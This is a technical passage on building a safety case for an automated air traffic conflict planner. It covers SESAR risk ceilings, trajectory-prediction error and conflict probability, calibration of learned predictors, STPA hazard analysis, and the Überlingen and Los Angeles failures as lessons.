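SESAR bases its assessment on the European Accident Incident Model, which represents a mid-air collision as the end of a chain. In *Integrated Risk Modelling in ATM*, Kilner and Llobet Lopez (2019) trace this chain through the barriers from strategic planning to the cockpit system, and call the final element of chance "providence". New conflicts can enter partway along the chain, from the air or the ground.

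The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives a maximum tolerable frequency for each stage.

| What happens | What stops it from going further | Maximum per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict before the tactical stage | Traffic planning | 10⁻¹ |
| Tactical conflict left over from planning | Tactical controller | 10⁻² |
| Tactical conflict caused by a crew or aircraft | Tactical controller | 10⁻³ |
| Imminent loss of separation | Collision prevention by air traffic control | 10⁻⁴ |
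| Imminent collision | Cockpit collision avoidance | 10⁻⁵ |
| Near collision | Geometry of the encounter | 10⁻⁶ |
| Mid-air collision | Nothing | 10⁻⁹ |

These are upper limits, rounded to powers of ten, not measurements of how well each barrier works. Planning may let through one conflict in ten, and the tactical controller one planned conflict in a hundred. The largest reduction, a factor of a thousand, is from near collisions to collisions, where only luck separates the two. A planner that changed the typical geometry of encounters, for instance by lining up more aircraft precisely on the same tracks, could make that reduction smaller without any change to the barriers.

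The separate line for crews and aircraft corrects the simple formula, because no planner can foresee an hour ahead that a pilot will climb through the wrong level. At the ceilings in the table, the tactical controller receives 100 planned conflicts and 10 sudden ones per 10,000 flight hours. A planner that removes 90 per cent of the planned conflicts leaves 10 of each kind, so the total falls by 82 per cent.

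To get from a ceiling to a requirement for one tool, SESAR divides it by the number of hazards assumed to share it and by a factor that reflects, among other things, how many aircraft a failure exposes. For planning tools, the ceiling for planned tactical conflicts is 10⁻², with 30 hazards and a factor of 2:

10⁻² ÷ (30 × 2) = 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour

A planning tool may therefore mislead the controller in this way about once in 6,000 flight hours. For a tactical tool, the ceiling is 10⁻⁴ and 25 hazards share it, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁶, or once in 500,000 flight hours. In a sector with 20 aircraft, these limits allow a planning tool one failure in 300 hours of operation and a tactical tool one in almost three years.

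The tactical limit is 83 times stricter because SESAR bases severity on the last barrier the failure gets through. When a planning tool fails, the tactical controller is still there as a barrier. The sponsors of the planner in the scope statement, which acts 17 to 25 minutes ahead, could use the more lenient limit only as long as they can show that the tactical controller remains effective.

The limits also depend on how many hazards analysts count. *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment*, a set of slides on a scheme shared by several service providers, assumes 100 hazards in each air traffic unit. If a new planner raised SESAR's 30 hazards to 40, every limit in that class, including those for equipment already in use, would have to fall by a quarter to stay within the same ceiling. Giving the planner its own allowance without reducing the others would raise the total risk allowed.

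SESAR's assessment used an older version of the model that includes a category for conflicts that air traffic control creates before the tactical stage. Later versions dropped this category, but sponsors of a forward planner would need it because it covers conflicts caused by the planner's bad speed changes.

### Why the shares cannot simply be multiplied

The formula is exact only if sponsors measure each share on the conflicts that reach that barrier. It gives the wrong answer when they test the planner on all traffic, test controllers on ordinary conflicts, and multiply the two results. This assumes the failures are independent, so that a conflict the planner fails to resolve is no harder than usual for the controller.

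Shared data can make the error large. In the illustrative table, the planner leaves 100,000 conflicts and controllers miss 10 of them. Suppose that in only one conflict in 10,000, the planner records a speed change that the crew never received. The planner counts the conflict as solved, and the controller's screen shows the same wrong prediction. If the controller trusts the screen every time, both miss another 100 conflicts. That brings the total to 110, compared with 100 without a planner.

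One of the designs in SESAR's assessment has such a connection. A single improved trajectory predictor, which combines flight plans with data sent down from the aircraft, feeds all the controllers' tools. Yet the assessment lists the tactical tool among the safeguards against a misleading planning tool, because it should "eventually pick up" the conflict. If the shared prediction is wrong, both tools may miss the conflict. SESAR requires the predictor to check that the aircraft data are available and valid, but a plausible wrong value could pass this check. The other safeguards, such as the controllers' own awareness of the traffic, depend less on the prediction. Even the cockpit system is not wholly separate, because it gets another aircraft's altitude from the same transponder that reports it to the ground.

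The FAA treats a hazard as high risk, even if it is extremely improbable, when one fault can defeat several components at once and cause a fatal accident. The example in its manual is a pair of backup computers that run the same software and so have the same bugs. A planner and a checker that both rely on one flight data server could fall under this rule. If so, their sponsors would have to give the checker another source of data or show that some other barrier would still catch the error.

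## Testing how far ahead the planner can predict

The first sub-claim in the scope statement is that few of the planner's speed changes will fail to remove a conflict or will create another. Whether this holds depends mostly on how well the planner can predict where two aircraft will be when their paths cross. The scope statement covers planning up to 25 minutes ahead, whereas the US Transportation Secretary has spoken of two hours.

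### How a trajectory predictor works

A trajectory predictor takes an aircraft's latest position, height and speed and moves it along its planned route in small steps. In cruise, each step needs little more than the airspeed and the forecast wind. In a climb or descent, the predictor also needs a model of how the aircraft performs. The standard one is EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA). Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, describe its energy balance, which in simplified form is:

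rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × energy share

An aircraft can use spare thrust to climb or to accelerate, and the energy share is the fraction that goes into climbing. BADA supplies only typical values for each aircraft type, so a particular flight's weight and settings may differ. If an airliner is 10 per cent lighter than the predictor assumes and all else is equal, an expected climb of 1,500 feet a minute becomes about 1,670. After six minutes the aircraft is 1,000 feet higher than predicted, an error equal to the vertical separation minimum.

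In cruise, the main prediction error comes from the wind, because crews normally hold a constant airspeed and let their speed over the ground vary. Delays in pilot response add a smaller error. For example, a jet at 480 knots that starts a turn 30 seconds late flies 4 nautical miles past the point where it should have turned.

In predictions further ahead, other errors can be larger than those caused by wind. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) includes schedule changes and storms among the causes of uncertainty. Two hours before a conflict, one of the aircraft may still be at the gate, and if it leaves ten minutes late, it will be 80 nautical miles behind its predicted position. A storm can send a whole stream of flights off the planned route.

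The predictor may also lack information about what the crew or controller intends. An aircraft might continue straight or turn left for a different runway, and averaging those two paths gives one it won't fly. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) handles a common case by predicting two paths for a flight, one that follows the controller's last instruction and one that goes directly to the sector exit.

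### From position errors to the chance of a conflict

Paielli and Erzberger (1996), in *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, worked out at NASA how to convert these errors into the probability of a conflict. For two aircraft in level flight, the method has five steps:

1. Predict both paths, and discard pairs of aircraft with a negligible chance of conflict.
2. Represent each aircraft's position error by a normal distribution (a bell curve), with separate spreads along and across the track. The flight management system corrects sideways errors, so that spread stays at roughly 1 nautical mile. The spread along the track grows with time.
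3. Combine the two aircraft's errors into a single error in their relative position. The calculation can then treat one aircraft's position as exact and assign all the error to the other.
4. Draw a circle of 5 nautical miles around the exact aircraft and extend it along the direction of relative motion, which gives a strip 10 miles wide.
5. Calculate how much of the combined distribution lies inside the strip.

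Paielli and Erzberger rescale the coordinates so that the last step needs only two values of the normal distribution. In ordinary distances, their result is:

chance of conflict = Φ((5 − d) ÷ s) − Φ((−5 − d) ÷ s)

Here d is the predicted distance at closest approach, s is the standard error of that distance, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

They used 0.25 nautical miles a minute, or 15 knots, as the typical rate at which the error along the track grows in cruise. The rate is higher in climbs and descents. They described the growth as roughly linear for predictions of up to 20 or 30 minutes, so using the same rate at two hours is an extrapolation.

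In simulations of 72 encounters, with a million random trials for each, the formula differed from the simulated results by at most 1.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the algebra is correct, but it doesn't test whether real prediction errors are normally distributed, because the simulated errors followed the same normal distribution that the formula assumes. The support for that assumption came from an earlier analysis of live traffic. A jet that detours around a storm may be much further from its predicted position than a normal distribution fitted to ordinary flights would suggest.

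The method also leaves out wind errors that both aircraft share. These errors matter little when the aircraft's paths cross at right angles, but on similar headings they partly cancel, so the chance of a conflict falls more slowly with look-ahead time than the formula implies. Paielli and Erzberger also accepted that some conflicts would remain after a manoeuvre, because human controllers would be available to catch them. Sponsors of a planner that replaces controllers would have to show which barrier would catch those conflicts instead.

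### A worked example

Two jets fly level at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles, and the predictor shows them reaching the crossing at the same moment. Ignoring sideways errors, we can calculate in four steps the chance that they actually pass within 5 nautical miles of each other.

1. After 15 minutes, each jet's standard error along its track is 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 nautical miles.
2. If one jet is *a* miles ahead of its predicted position and the other is *b* miles ahead, their closest approach is the difference between *a* and *b* divided by √2. The √2 appears because both jets are moving towards the crossing.
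3. The two errors are independent, so their difference has a standard error of 3.75 × √2. Dividing by √2 gives 3.75 again, so the miss distance has the same standard error as one jet's position.
4. Five miles is 5 ÷ 3.75 = 1.33 standard errors. A normal variable falls within 1.33 standard errors of its mean 82 per cent of the time.

Including a sideways error of 1 mile for each jet would lower that figure only to 80 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for longer look-ahead times and for a second pair of jets, which the predictor shows passing 10 miles apart.

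| Look-ahead time | Standard error (nautical miles) | Chance of conflict if predicted to meet exactly | Chance of conflict if predicted to pass 10 miles apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.75 | 82% | 9% |
| 20 minutes | 5 | 68% | 16% |
| 30 minutes | 7.5 | 50% | 23% |
| 1 hour | 15 | 26% | 21% |
| 90 minutes | 22.5 | 18% | 16% |
| 2 hours | 30 | 13% | 13% |

The prediction clearly distinguishes a dangerous pair of jets from a fairly safe one 15 minutes ahead, but hardly does so two hours ahead. The figures in the third column fall because the prediction is less certain, not because the jets are safer.

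The two-hour figure depends on how the error is extrapolated. If the error grew at 10 knots, the lowest rate that Paielli and Erzberger plotted, the figure would be 20 per cent. It would be 32 per cent if wind errors partly averaged out, so that after 20 minutes the error grew only with the square root of time. Even then, about two out of three pairs predicted to meet exactly would not come into conflict. Late departures and storms would lower the figure.

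The example also shows a weakness in the scope statement. Slowing one jet by 20 knots for 15 minutes puts it 5 miles behind where it would have been, but at a right-angle crossing this opens a gap of only 5 ÷ √2, or about 3.5 miles, and the chance of a conflict falls from 82 to 64 per cent. The planner would have to propose a new route or level for this pair. The scope statement should let it send a speed change only if the remaining chance of conflict is below a stated limit.

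### Controlled arrival times and re-planning

Crews could stop the error from growing by adjusting their speed to reach the crossing at a set time. If each jet kept to its time with a standard error of 30 seconds, or 4 nautical miles, the pair predicted to meet would have a 79 per cent chance of conflict at any look-ahead time. Even two hours ahead, the planner could then cut that chance to 1 per cent by moving one jet's time by about two and a half minutes.

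However, Paielli and Erzberger note that using the throttle to correct for wind tends to be inefficient in cruise. If a jet can vary its speed by only 20 knots, it also cannot keep to its time when the wind error is larger than that, which would happen on about 18 per cent of flights at a standard error of 15 knots. A controlled time doesn't help with a storm on the route either.

Of 100 pairs of aircraft that the predictor shows meeting exactly in two hours, about 13 would really come into conflict. Re-planning, which repeats the prediction every few minutes, lets the planner discard most of the other 87 as better information arrives and act on the pairs that still look dangerous at 20 minutes. But the safety case could not count those conflicts as removed any earlier than that. If the planner failed before then, controllers would have to find them.

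### Duffy's two-hour claim

At a Semafor event in Washington on 17 April 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that new software would notify a controller of a conflict, and the controller could then slightly change one aircraft's path. According to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, Duffy said this would remove the conflict "an hour and a half, two hours before the conflict even happens". In a longer version of the quotation in Travel Tomorrow, Duffy contrasts this with seeing a conflict 15 minutes ahead.

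This claim does not hold for two particular aircraft flying without controlled times. In the worked example, between 82 and 87 per cent of such notices would concern pairs that would not come into conflict, even though the predictor showed them meeting exactly. A slight change of path would do little to prevent the remaining conflicts. Two hours ahead, increasing the predicted miss distance from zero to 10 miles reduces the chance of a conflict only from 13.2 to 12.5 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the planner would need a predicted miss distance of nearly 70 miles.

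A change of level works better, because height errors in level cruise are typically only about 100 feet. If one jet moves to another level two hours ahead and both then hold their levels, they will stay apart however wrong the wind forecast is. But in most cases the move would be unnecessary, and it might put the jet in the way of other traffic. The protection also ends if either crew climbs to save fuel or descends to avoid turbulence. The safety case could rely on this separation only if the planner checked every later change of level against the original plan.

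A two-hour plan can, however, reduce the number of flights in crowded periods, because predicting how many flights will arrive is easier than predicting the gap between two of them. In a sector that receives a steady 40 flights an hour, 10 are due in a given quarter-hour. The two-hour error of 30 miles is about 3.75 minutes of flying. A flight due in the middle of the quarter-hour will almost certainly still arrive within it, but flights due near the start or end may fall outside it, and flights due just before or after may fall inside. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the count is about 1.7 flights. Even with a timing error of 10 minutes per flight, it is only about 2.5.

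That is accurate enough to identify many of the busy periods. By the square law, cutting peak traffic by 10 per cent removes about 19 per cent of the conflicts in that peak, and nobody needs to know which pairs of aircraft would have been involved. In a safety case, this would count as a reduction in the number of conflicts arising, provided managers did not use the quieter periods to accept more flights.

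Duffy may have had something like this in mind. AVweb also reports that the tool would look for periods when arrivals and departures are too concentrated and could shift flight times slightly. The FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence to Deploy State-of-the-Art Air Traffic Control Software* (2026) describes SMART as an enhancement to a system that balances demand with capacity.

### Errors in sector demand forecasts

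Predicted sector counts also contain errors, which traffic managers have not always been able to see. *Analysis of Uncertainty in ETMS Aggregate Demand Predictions* (Smith and Gilbo, 2005) models the actual count as the predicted count plus a random error, which the US system of the time ignored. The Volpe Center, the US transport department's research centre, later found that the system's successor also gave each prediction as a single number, and warned that this could mislead managers. For example, a forecast of 14 flights looks acceptable in a sector that can take 15, but if the standard error is 2 flights, the sector will exceed its limit more than one time in five.

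*Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) points out that flight plans and estimated entry times leave uncertain how much traffic will arrive in a short interval. *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (2025) describes separate machine-learning predictors for 1,534 US sectors, using 172 days of data. Their accuracy was high in the quietest sectors and in those with more than 450 flights a day, and lowest in sectors with roughly 100 to 200. Sponsors should therefore report accuracy for the sectors where the planner will be used, since a national average could hide poor results there.

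Forecasts are also hard to score once people use them. If managers see a predicted overload and delay five flights, the overload never happens, and a simple comparison of predicted and actual traffic would count a correct warning as a mistake. Shadow operation, in which the planner's output does not affect traffic, avoids part of this problem, but managers still act on the existing system's forecasts.

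### Missed and false alerts from conflict probes

Conflict probes have the same scoring problem, because controllers resolve most real conflicts before they occur. FAA analysts therefore shifted recorded flights in time so that some of them would conflict. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) used the results to assess the FAA en route computer system's probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead.

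With its existing settings, the probe gave timely warning of about 92 per cent of conflicts in Washington's airspace and 94 per cent in Chicago's. In nearly all the other conflicts, the alert came late, which the analysts counted as a miss. The false alarm rate was about 8 per cent in Washington and 13 per cent in Chicago, but the probe still produced about nine false alerts for every true one in Washington.

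The figures are compatible because conflicts are rare. The Washington test had about 17,000 encounters (pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other). If 1 per cent of them, or 170, were conflicts, a share that fits the published rates, the probe would catch 156. It would also raise false alerts on 8.2 per cent of the other 16,830 encounters. That is 1,380 false alerts, almost nine for each true one.

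The false alarm rate also depends on which encounters analysts include. Many pairs of aircraft 24 miles apart would never worry a controller, and each one the probe correctly ignores lowers the rate. Adding these easy cases does not change the share of alerts that are true, so that share is more useful for a planner's safety case. This share also matters for how controllers respond, given how rarely they checked URET's alerts.

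Better settings reduced the Washington ratio to four false alerts for each true one. At Chicago the ratio fell from about seven to three, but that change worked by excluding encounters in which an aircraft was well off its assigned route. Although excluding them makes sense for judging the probe's calculations, these encounters are among the most important for a planner that acts on its own predictions, because the computer may be unable to predict what the off-route aircraft will do next. The planner's sponsors should report those encounters separately.

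In *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee studied a probe that had each aircraft's position and velocity but no flight plan, partly to estimate the errors caused by not knowing intent. Sponsors could run a similar test by withholding planned turns and level changes from the planner. The result would indicate how much a missing or outdated flight plan could worsen its predictions.

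With a level 4 planner, each false alert could also become an unnecessary speed change.

### What learned predictors have achieved

Recent learned predictors produce many possible paths instead of one. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 1.15 million short stretches of flight around San Francisco, recorded over 12 days. The models used about two minutes of movement to predict roughly the next two. The average error at the end of the predicted period was 3,480 metres for a forecast based on constant speed and direction, 2,157 metres for a single path from the largest model, and 577 metres for the closest of 20 paths.

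The 577 metres measures whether the model can produce a path close to the true one. It is not the accuracy a planner would get, because nobody knows beforehand which of the 20 paths is right. *Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction with Conditional Flow Matching*, by Figuet, Krauth and Barry, used the same family of methods to predict 60 seconds ahead. These horizons are close to those of the ground alert, so neither result is evidence about planning an hour or two ahead.

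Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti studied whole climbs and descents in 29 days of British radar data. Their program starts with many versions of an aircraft's performance, learned from past flights, and gives more weight to those that match each new radar return. It predicted the time to the top of the climb with an average error of 5.2 seconds, compared with 9.7 seconds for a simpler method that also updated with the radar. BADA, run once at the start of the recorded climb, was wrong by 96 seconds.

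The comparison with BADA makes the new method look better than it is, because the 5.2 seconds is an average over predictions made throughout the climb, including its last moments. The method also needs radar returns from the climb itself, but a forward planner often has to predict a climb before takeoff, when only the typical performance of the aircraft type is available.

### Calibration

A planner can work with large errors if it estimates their size accurately. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches what happens. *AeroCast* (2026) defines it as agreement between the confidence level of a model's intervals and the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If a calibrated planner gives each of 1,000 pairs of aircraft a 10 per cent chance of conflict, about 100 pairs should conflict when nobody intervenes.

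Prediction intervals are often too narrow. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) predicts how many departures US airports could handle, with intervals meant to contain the true figure 90 per cent of the time. At Atlanta, they did so only 58 per cent of the time. A two-hour plan that relied on them would often have scheduled more departures than the airport could handle, or held flights back unnecessarily.

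A model's accuracy can also improve while its calibration gets worse. When Petit and colleagues enlarged their model, its average errors fell, but its score for the whole predicted distribution got worse at the end of the two minutes. On a geometric average, the larger models assigned the aircraft's true position about an eighth of the probability density that the smallest one did. Choosing the model with the smallest average error would have left a developer with a worse one for calculating conflict probabilities.

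Sponsors also need to show that the planner separates dangerous pairs of aircraft from safe ones, because a planner that gave every pair the same average chance of conflict would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

An overall figure can hide serious failures in small groups. The invented results below are for intervals that should contain 95 per cent of outcomes.

| Conditions | Predictions | Outcomes inside the interval | Share |
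|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise in fair weather | 9,000 | 8,730 | 97% |
| Climbs and descents | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| Near storms | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,520 | 95% |

The total looks almost perfect, although the planner is badly overconfident near storms. To find such failures, sponsors should choose the groups before seeing any results, test the planner on days not used in its training, and count the outcomes that fall inside the intervals for each group and look-ahead time. Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti split their data by whole days, which makes the test less likely to include weather from the training data.

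The same forecast error affects every flight around a storm, so the effective sample size for 200 such flights is closer to the number of separate storms than to 200. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of its simulations predicted the performance of real flights without specific knowledge of the conditions those flights met. A 70 per cent success rate would be fine for prediction intervals labelled 70 per cent, but dangerous if they were labelled 95 per cent.

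Sponsors should test climb predictions made before take-off separately from those made once radar has shown how fast the aircraft is climbing. They should also separate uninterrupted climbs from those that a controller stops partway. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) includes a test of how well the Bluebird digital twin's predictor quantifies uncertainty.

**Rare aircraft types.** In the British data, the program had 16,931 climbs by the Boeing 737-800 to learn from but only 61 by the Boeing 787-10. Its average timing error in descent was 6.6 seconds for the 737-800 and 9.1 seconds for the 787-10. For the Pilatus PC-12, a small turboprop, the simpler method did better in both climb and descent. Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti left calibration for later work, and they would need more 787-10 flights to do it, since the test data had only 12 descents. Even if all 12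 had fallen inside a 95 per cent prediction interval, the true share of descents that do so could be as low as 78 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the share is at least 95 per cent takes 59 flights without a miss.

Safety targets require errors to be much rarer than these. To show that no more than one in 10,000 of a planner's predictions is dangerously wrong, sponsors need about 30,000 independent predictions without such an error. That is feasible for common jets in cruise, but not for a type that appears a few times a day. The scope statement should therefore list the aircraft types for which the planner has passed this test, and leave the others to the controller until there is enough data.

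## Finding the ways the hand-off can fail

A planner that predicts traffic accurately can still contribute to an accident, for example if its message reaches the crew ten minutes late or the controller in the next sector reverses the change. Sponsors need to find these failures before the planner handles any traffic. Functional hazard assessment looks for them by starting from what the system is supposed to do, while systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the instructions that pass between the system's parts.

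### Functional hazard assessment

Analysts list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, or went wrong without anyone noticing. For each failure, they describe the worst credible effect, give it a severity class and set a limit on how often it may occur, for example with the FAA's risk matrix.

The scope statement lists sending speed changes as one of the planner's functions. If this function stops and an alarm sounds, the controllers go back to resolving every conflict themselves, which adds to their workload. If it stops silently, they may leave conflicts to a planner that is no longer resolving them. If it sends wrong speeds, it may bring aircraft closer together. A silent stop is more dangerous than one with an alarm, so the assessment should produce a requirement for an alarm as well as a limit on how often the function may fail.

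This method suits equipment that breaks. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that traditional safety engineering depends on three assumptions that AI systems undermine: a responsible person can take over, the system behaves predictably enough to test, and its operating conditions are well defined. Their main example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to act faster than any driver could. A planner working 17 minutes ahead comes closer to meeting the first and third assumptions, because a controller has time to take over and the operating limits exclude storms. Predictability is harder to defend if the planner relies on learned models. Rueß and Burton also point out that parts can interact in ways nobody could predict by studying each part alone, and a list of broken functions will tend to miss those interactions.

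### STPA applied to one speed change

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. It has four steps:

1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a collision, and the hazard is two aircraft closer than the separation minimum.
2. Draw a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. The planner, the controller and the cockpit alert all instruct the crew, and radar reports the result to the ground.
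3. For each instruction, ask when it would be hazardous not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to keep it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out how each of these could happen, and write a requirement to prevent it.

Suppose that at 14:00 the planner predicts a conflict between jets A and B, which are cruising at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles. A will reach the crossing first, at 14:25, and B will come within 3.5 nautical miles of A. The planner decides to slow B by 20 knots. If B slows down when the controller's veto window closes at 14:02, the jets will pass about 9 nautical miles apart.

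An instruction to slow down may never reach the crew, either because the planner missed the conflict or because the data link lost the message. The lost message is worse if the planner marks the conflict as solved, because the controller then has less reason to look at it. The planner should count a conflict as solved only when the crew has accepted the instruction and radar shows the jet slowing down.

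**Given wrongly.** If the planner slows A instead of B, A loses its lead and the jets pass about 2 miles apart, which is worse than if the planner had done nothing. Similar call signs could cause this mistake. A checker should recalculate the crossing with the call sign actually in the message.

**The message comes too late.** After about 14:19, a 20-knot speed change can no longer open a gap of 5 miles. A late message may also undo the controller's remedy. If the controller has turned B to pass in front of A, slowing B brings the two closer. Each message therefore needs an expiry time, after which the crew cannot accept it.

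**A speed restriction can stay in force too long.** Jet C is following B on the same route, 15 miles behind, at 480 knots. It gains a mile every three minutes, so the gap shrinks to 5 miles at 14:32, seven minutes after the crossing that B was slowed for. By then B may be in another sector, where the controller doesn't know why it is flying slowly. The planner should send both the start and the end of each restriction, for example by telling the crew to resume normal speed after a named point.

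Nothing has broken in the jet C case, so a functional hazard assessment could easily miss it. However, STPA gives no probabilities, and sponsors still need severity classes and rates to compare the hazards with the safety target.

### Wrong predictions, outdated plans and knock-on conflicts

A confident but wrong prediction often comes from a fact the planner lacks, such as that the crew never received a speed instruction. The first sign would be an aircraft that does not behave as predicted, but position alone is a poor guide. If B never slows down, it moves away from its predicted position at 20 knots, hardly faster than the 15 knots typical of a wind error. Waiting does not help, because both errors grow at a steady rate. Ground speed is a better guide. If radar shows no drop in B's ground speed within two or three minutes, the planner should stop treating the conflict as solved and alert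 the controller, who would still have about 20 minutes to act.

Plans can also become outdated. Suppose an airport that was landing 40 flights an hour closes a runway and can land only 20. If the planner keeps delivering 40, ten surplus flights will be in the air after half an hour. The same can happen when a storm closes a route. The first signs would be crews asking to leave their routes, or a landing rate below the planned one. Kent and colleagues' research planner, Mallard, replans every few seconds. This updates what the planner will do next, but crews keep flying the clearances they already have. Each plan should therefore list the facts it depends on, such as the runways in use and the forecast. When one of those facts changes, the planner should hold back its unsent clearances and show the controller which clearances already issued depended on that fact.

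A fix can also create a conflict further along the route, which Kent and colleagues warn may be more severe than the original. Mallard's repeated simulations guard against this, but they leave out flights due to enter the sector more than 15 minutes later. A slowed jet could come into conflict with one of those flights after 40 minutes. Mallard might detect this in a later cycle, but it would then have less time and fewer options to resolve it.

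The average number of new conflicts created by each fix would give an early warning that the planner is falling behind. If the average is 0.1, clearing 100 conflicts takes 100 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 111 fixes. At 0.5 it takes 200, and at 1 or more the planner never catches up. The average would probably rise with traffic, because there are fewer gaps to move aircraft into, so sponsors should set a level at which the sector starts to accept fewer flights.

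### Traffic too dense for people to manage unaided

If the planner works well, managers may accept more flights than controllers could handle without it. Suppose controllers can manage 20 aircraft in a sector alone and 28 with the planner, a 40% increase, which matches the sectors that gained most from iFACTS. If the planner stops when there are 28 aircraft in the sector, the controllers have about twice as many pairs of aircraft to watch as they would with 20.

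Each flight takes half an hour to cross the sector, so about 28 leave every 30 minutes. Even if no more flights enter, the number in the sector takes almost nine minutes to fall from 28 to 20. If the neighbouring sectors need ten minutes to stop the flow, the total is almost 19 minutes. Mallard checks that traffic would stay apart for 15 minutes without further instructions, which is almost four minutes too short.

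The same figures give a safe limit on the number of aircraft in the sector. If stopping the flow takes ten minutes and separation is ensured for 15, the surplus aircraft have five minutes to leave. If the sector holds 24 aircraft, four leave in that time and 20 remain. The sector should therefore accept at most 24, and only if the controllers have kept the vigilance and skill to manage 20. The first sign of trouble would be staff coming to regard peaks above 24 as normal.

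### Conflicting instructions: the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Neither this accident nor the computer failures in Los Angeles and Britain described below involved AI, but all three show how people and automated systems can fail together.

The official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), describes two aircraft cruising at 36,000 feet on tracks that crossed at right angles. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport, using a second screen and a second frequency.

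| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which a normal descent would have preserved separation |
| 21:34:42 | The cockpit systems warn both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The cockpit systems order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
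| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when the cockpit order to climb arrived. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, twice pointed out the order. The commander's instructor, who was in charge, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was on their left.

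The crew's rules were contradictory. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a cockpit order but described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the manoeuvre against the cockpit order as immediate causes, and the inconsistent rules and night staffing as underlying causes. In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to obey the cockpit order even when a controller contradicts it.

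A clear rule does not guarantee that crews will follow it. A forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) reproduces a news summary of the Swiss report on a 2011 near-collision close to Bern. One crew followed the cockpit orders at first, then obeyed the controller instead. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that the problem continued after the rules in force in 2002 were replaced.

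A planner would add another source of instructions. If it replanned every few seconds, it might detect the Boeing leaving its level and send a correction while the crew were obeying the cockpit order. The planner might have no record of that order, because the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report it. The BFU recommended work on sending such orders to the ground automatically, and a planner's safety case should require that link or an equivalent.

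Every manual should rank the cockpit order first, the controller second and the planner third. The planner should send nothing to an aircraft within a few minutes of a conflict. A crew asking which of two instructions to follow would be an early sign of trouble, and sponsors should investigate every such query, even if the aircraft were never close to each other.

### Disagreement between neighbouring sectors

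The controller in neighbouring Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft at 21:33:24, 25 seconds before the last chance of a normal descent. From 21:33:36 the centre tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but technicians had switched off the direct lines. The crews were on Zurich's frequency, and Karlsruhe had no quick way to reach the controller there who could act on the danger.

Two planners could also cancel out each other's corrections while both were working properly. Suppose jets A and B are due to cross too close together near a sector boundary, and each sector's planner responds by slowing the jet on its own side by 20 knots. Both jets then arrive late by the same amount and still pass 3.5 miles apart. Each planner's simulation showed a safe crossing because it kept the other jet's speed constant.

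The first sign of this problem would be repeated differences between one sector's expected time for handing over a flight and the next sector's expected time for receiving it. To prevent the problem, the sectors need one agreed plan for each flight and a rule about which planner may change that plan. If the sectors haven't agreed by a set time, the flight should keep its existing clearance and the controllers should take over the conflict. The controllers also need a telephone line that does not depend on the planner's network.

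### Corrupted data: the Los Angeles failure

On 30 April 2014, the en route computer system for the Los Angeles area failed while processing the flight plan of a U-2, a military reconnaissance aircraft that flies at about 60,000 feet. CBS News' *FAA says U-2 spy plane data snarled L.A. air traffic* reports the FAA's statement on the cause. The software detected an apparent contradiction between the aircraft's altitude and its use of visual flight rules, and tried to route it to 10,000 feet. Keeping it clear of all the lower traffic used so much memory that the computer's other flight processing stopped.

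Carrier Management (2014) published a more detailed account from unnamed insiders. They said the flight plan contained no altitude and its route entered and left the area several times, which brought it close to the system's data limit for one flight. A controller typed in the usual altitude, but the system began checking every altitude from the ground up and then restarted repeatedly. The two accounts differ on the trigger, but in both the computer ran out of capacity while trying to separate one unusual aircraft from everything else.

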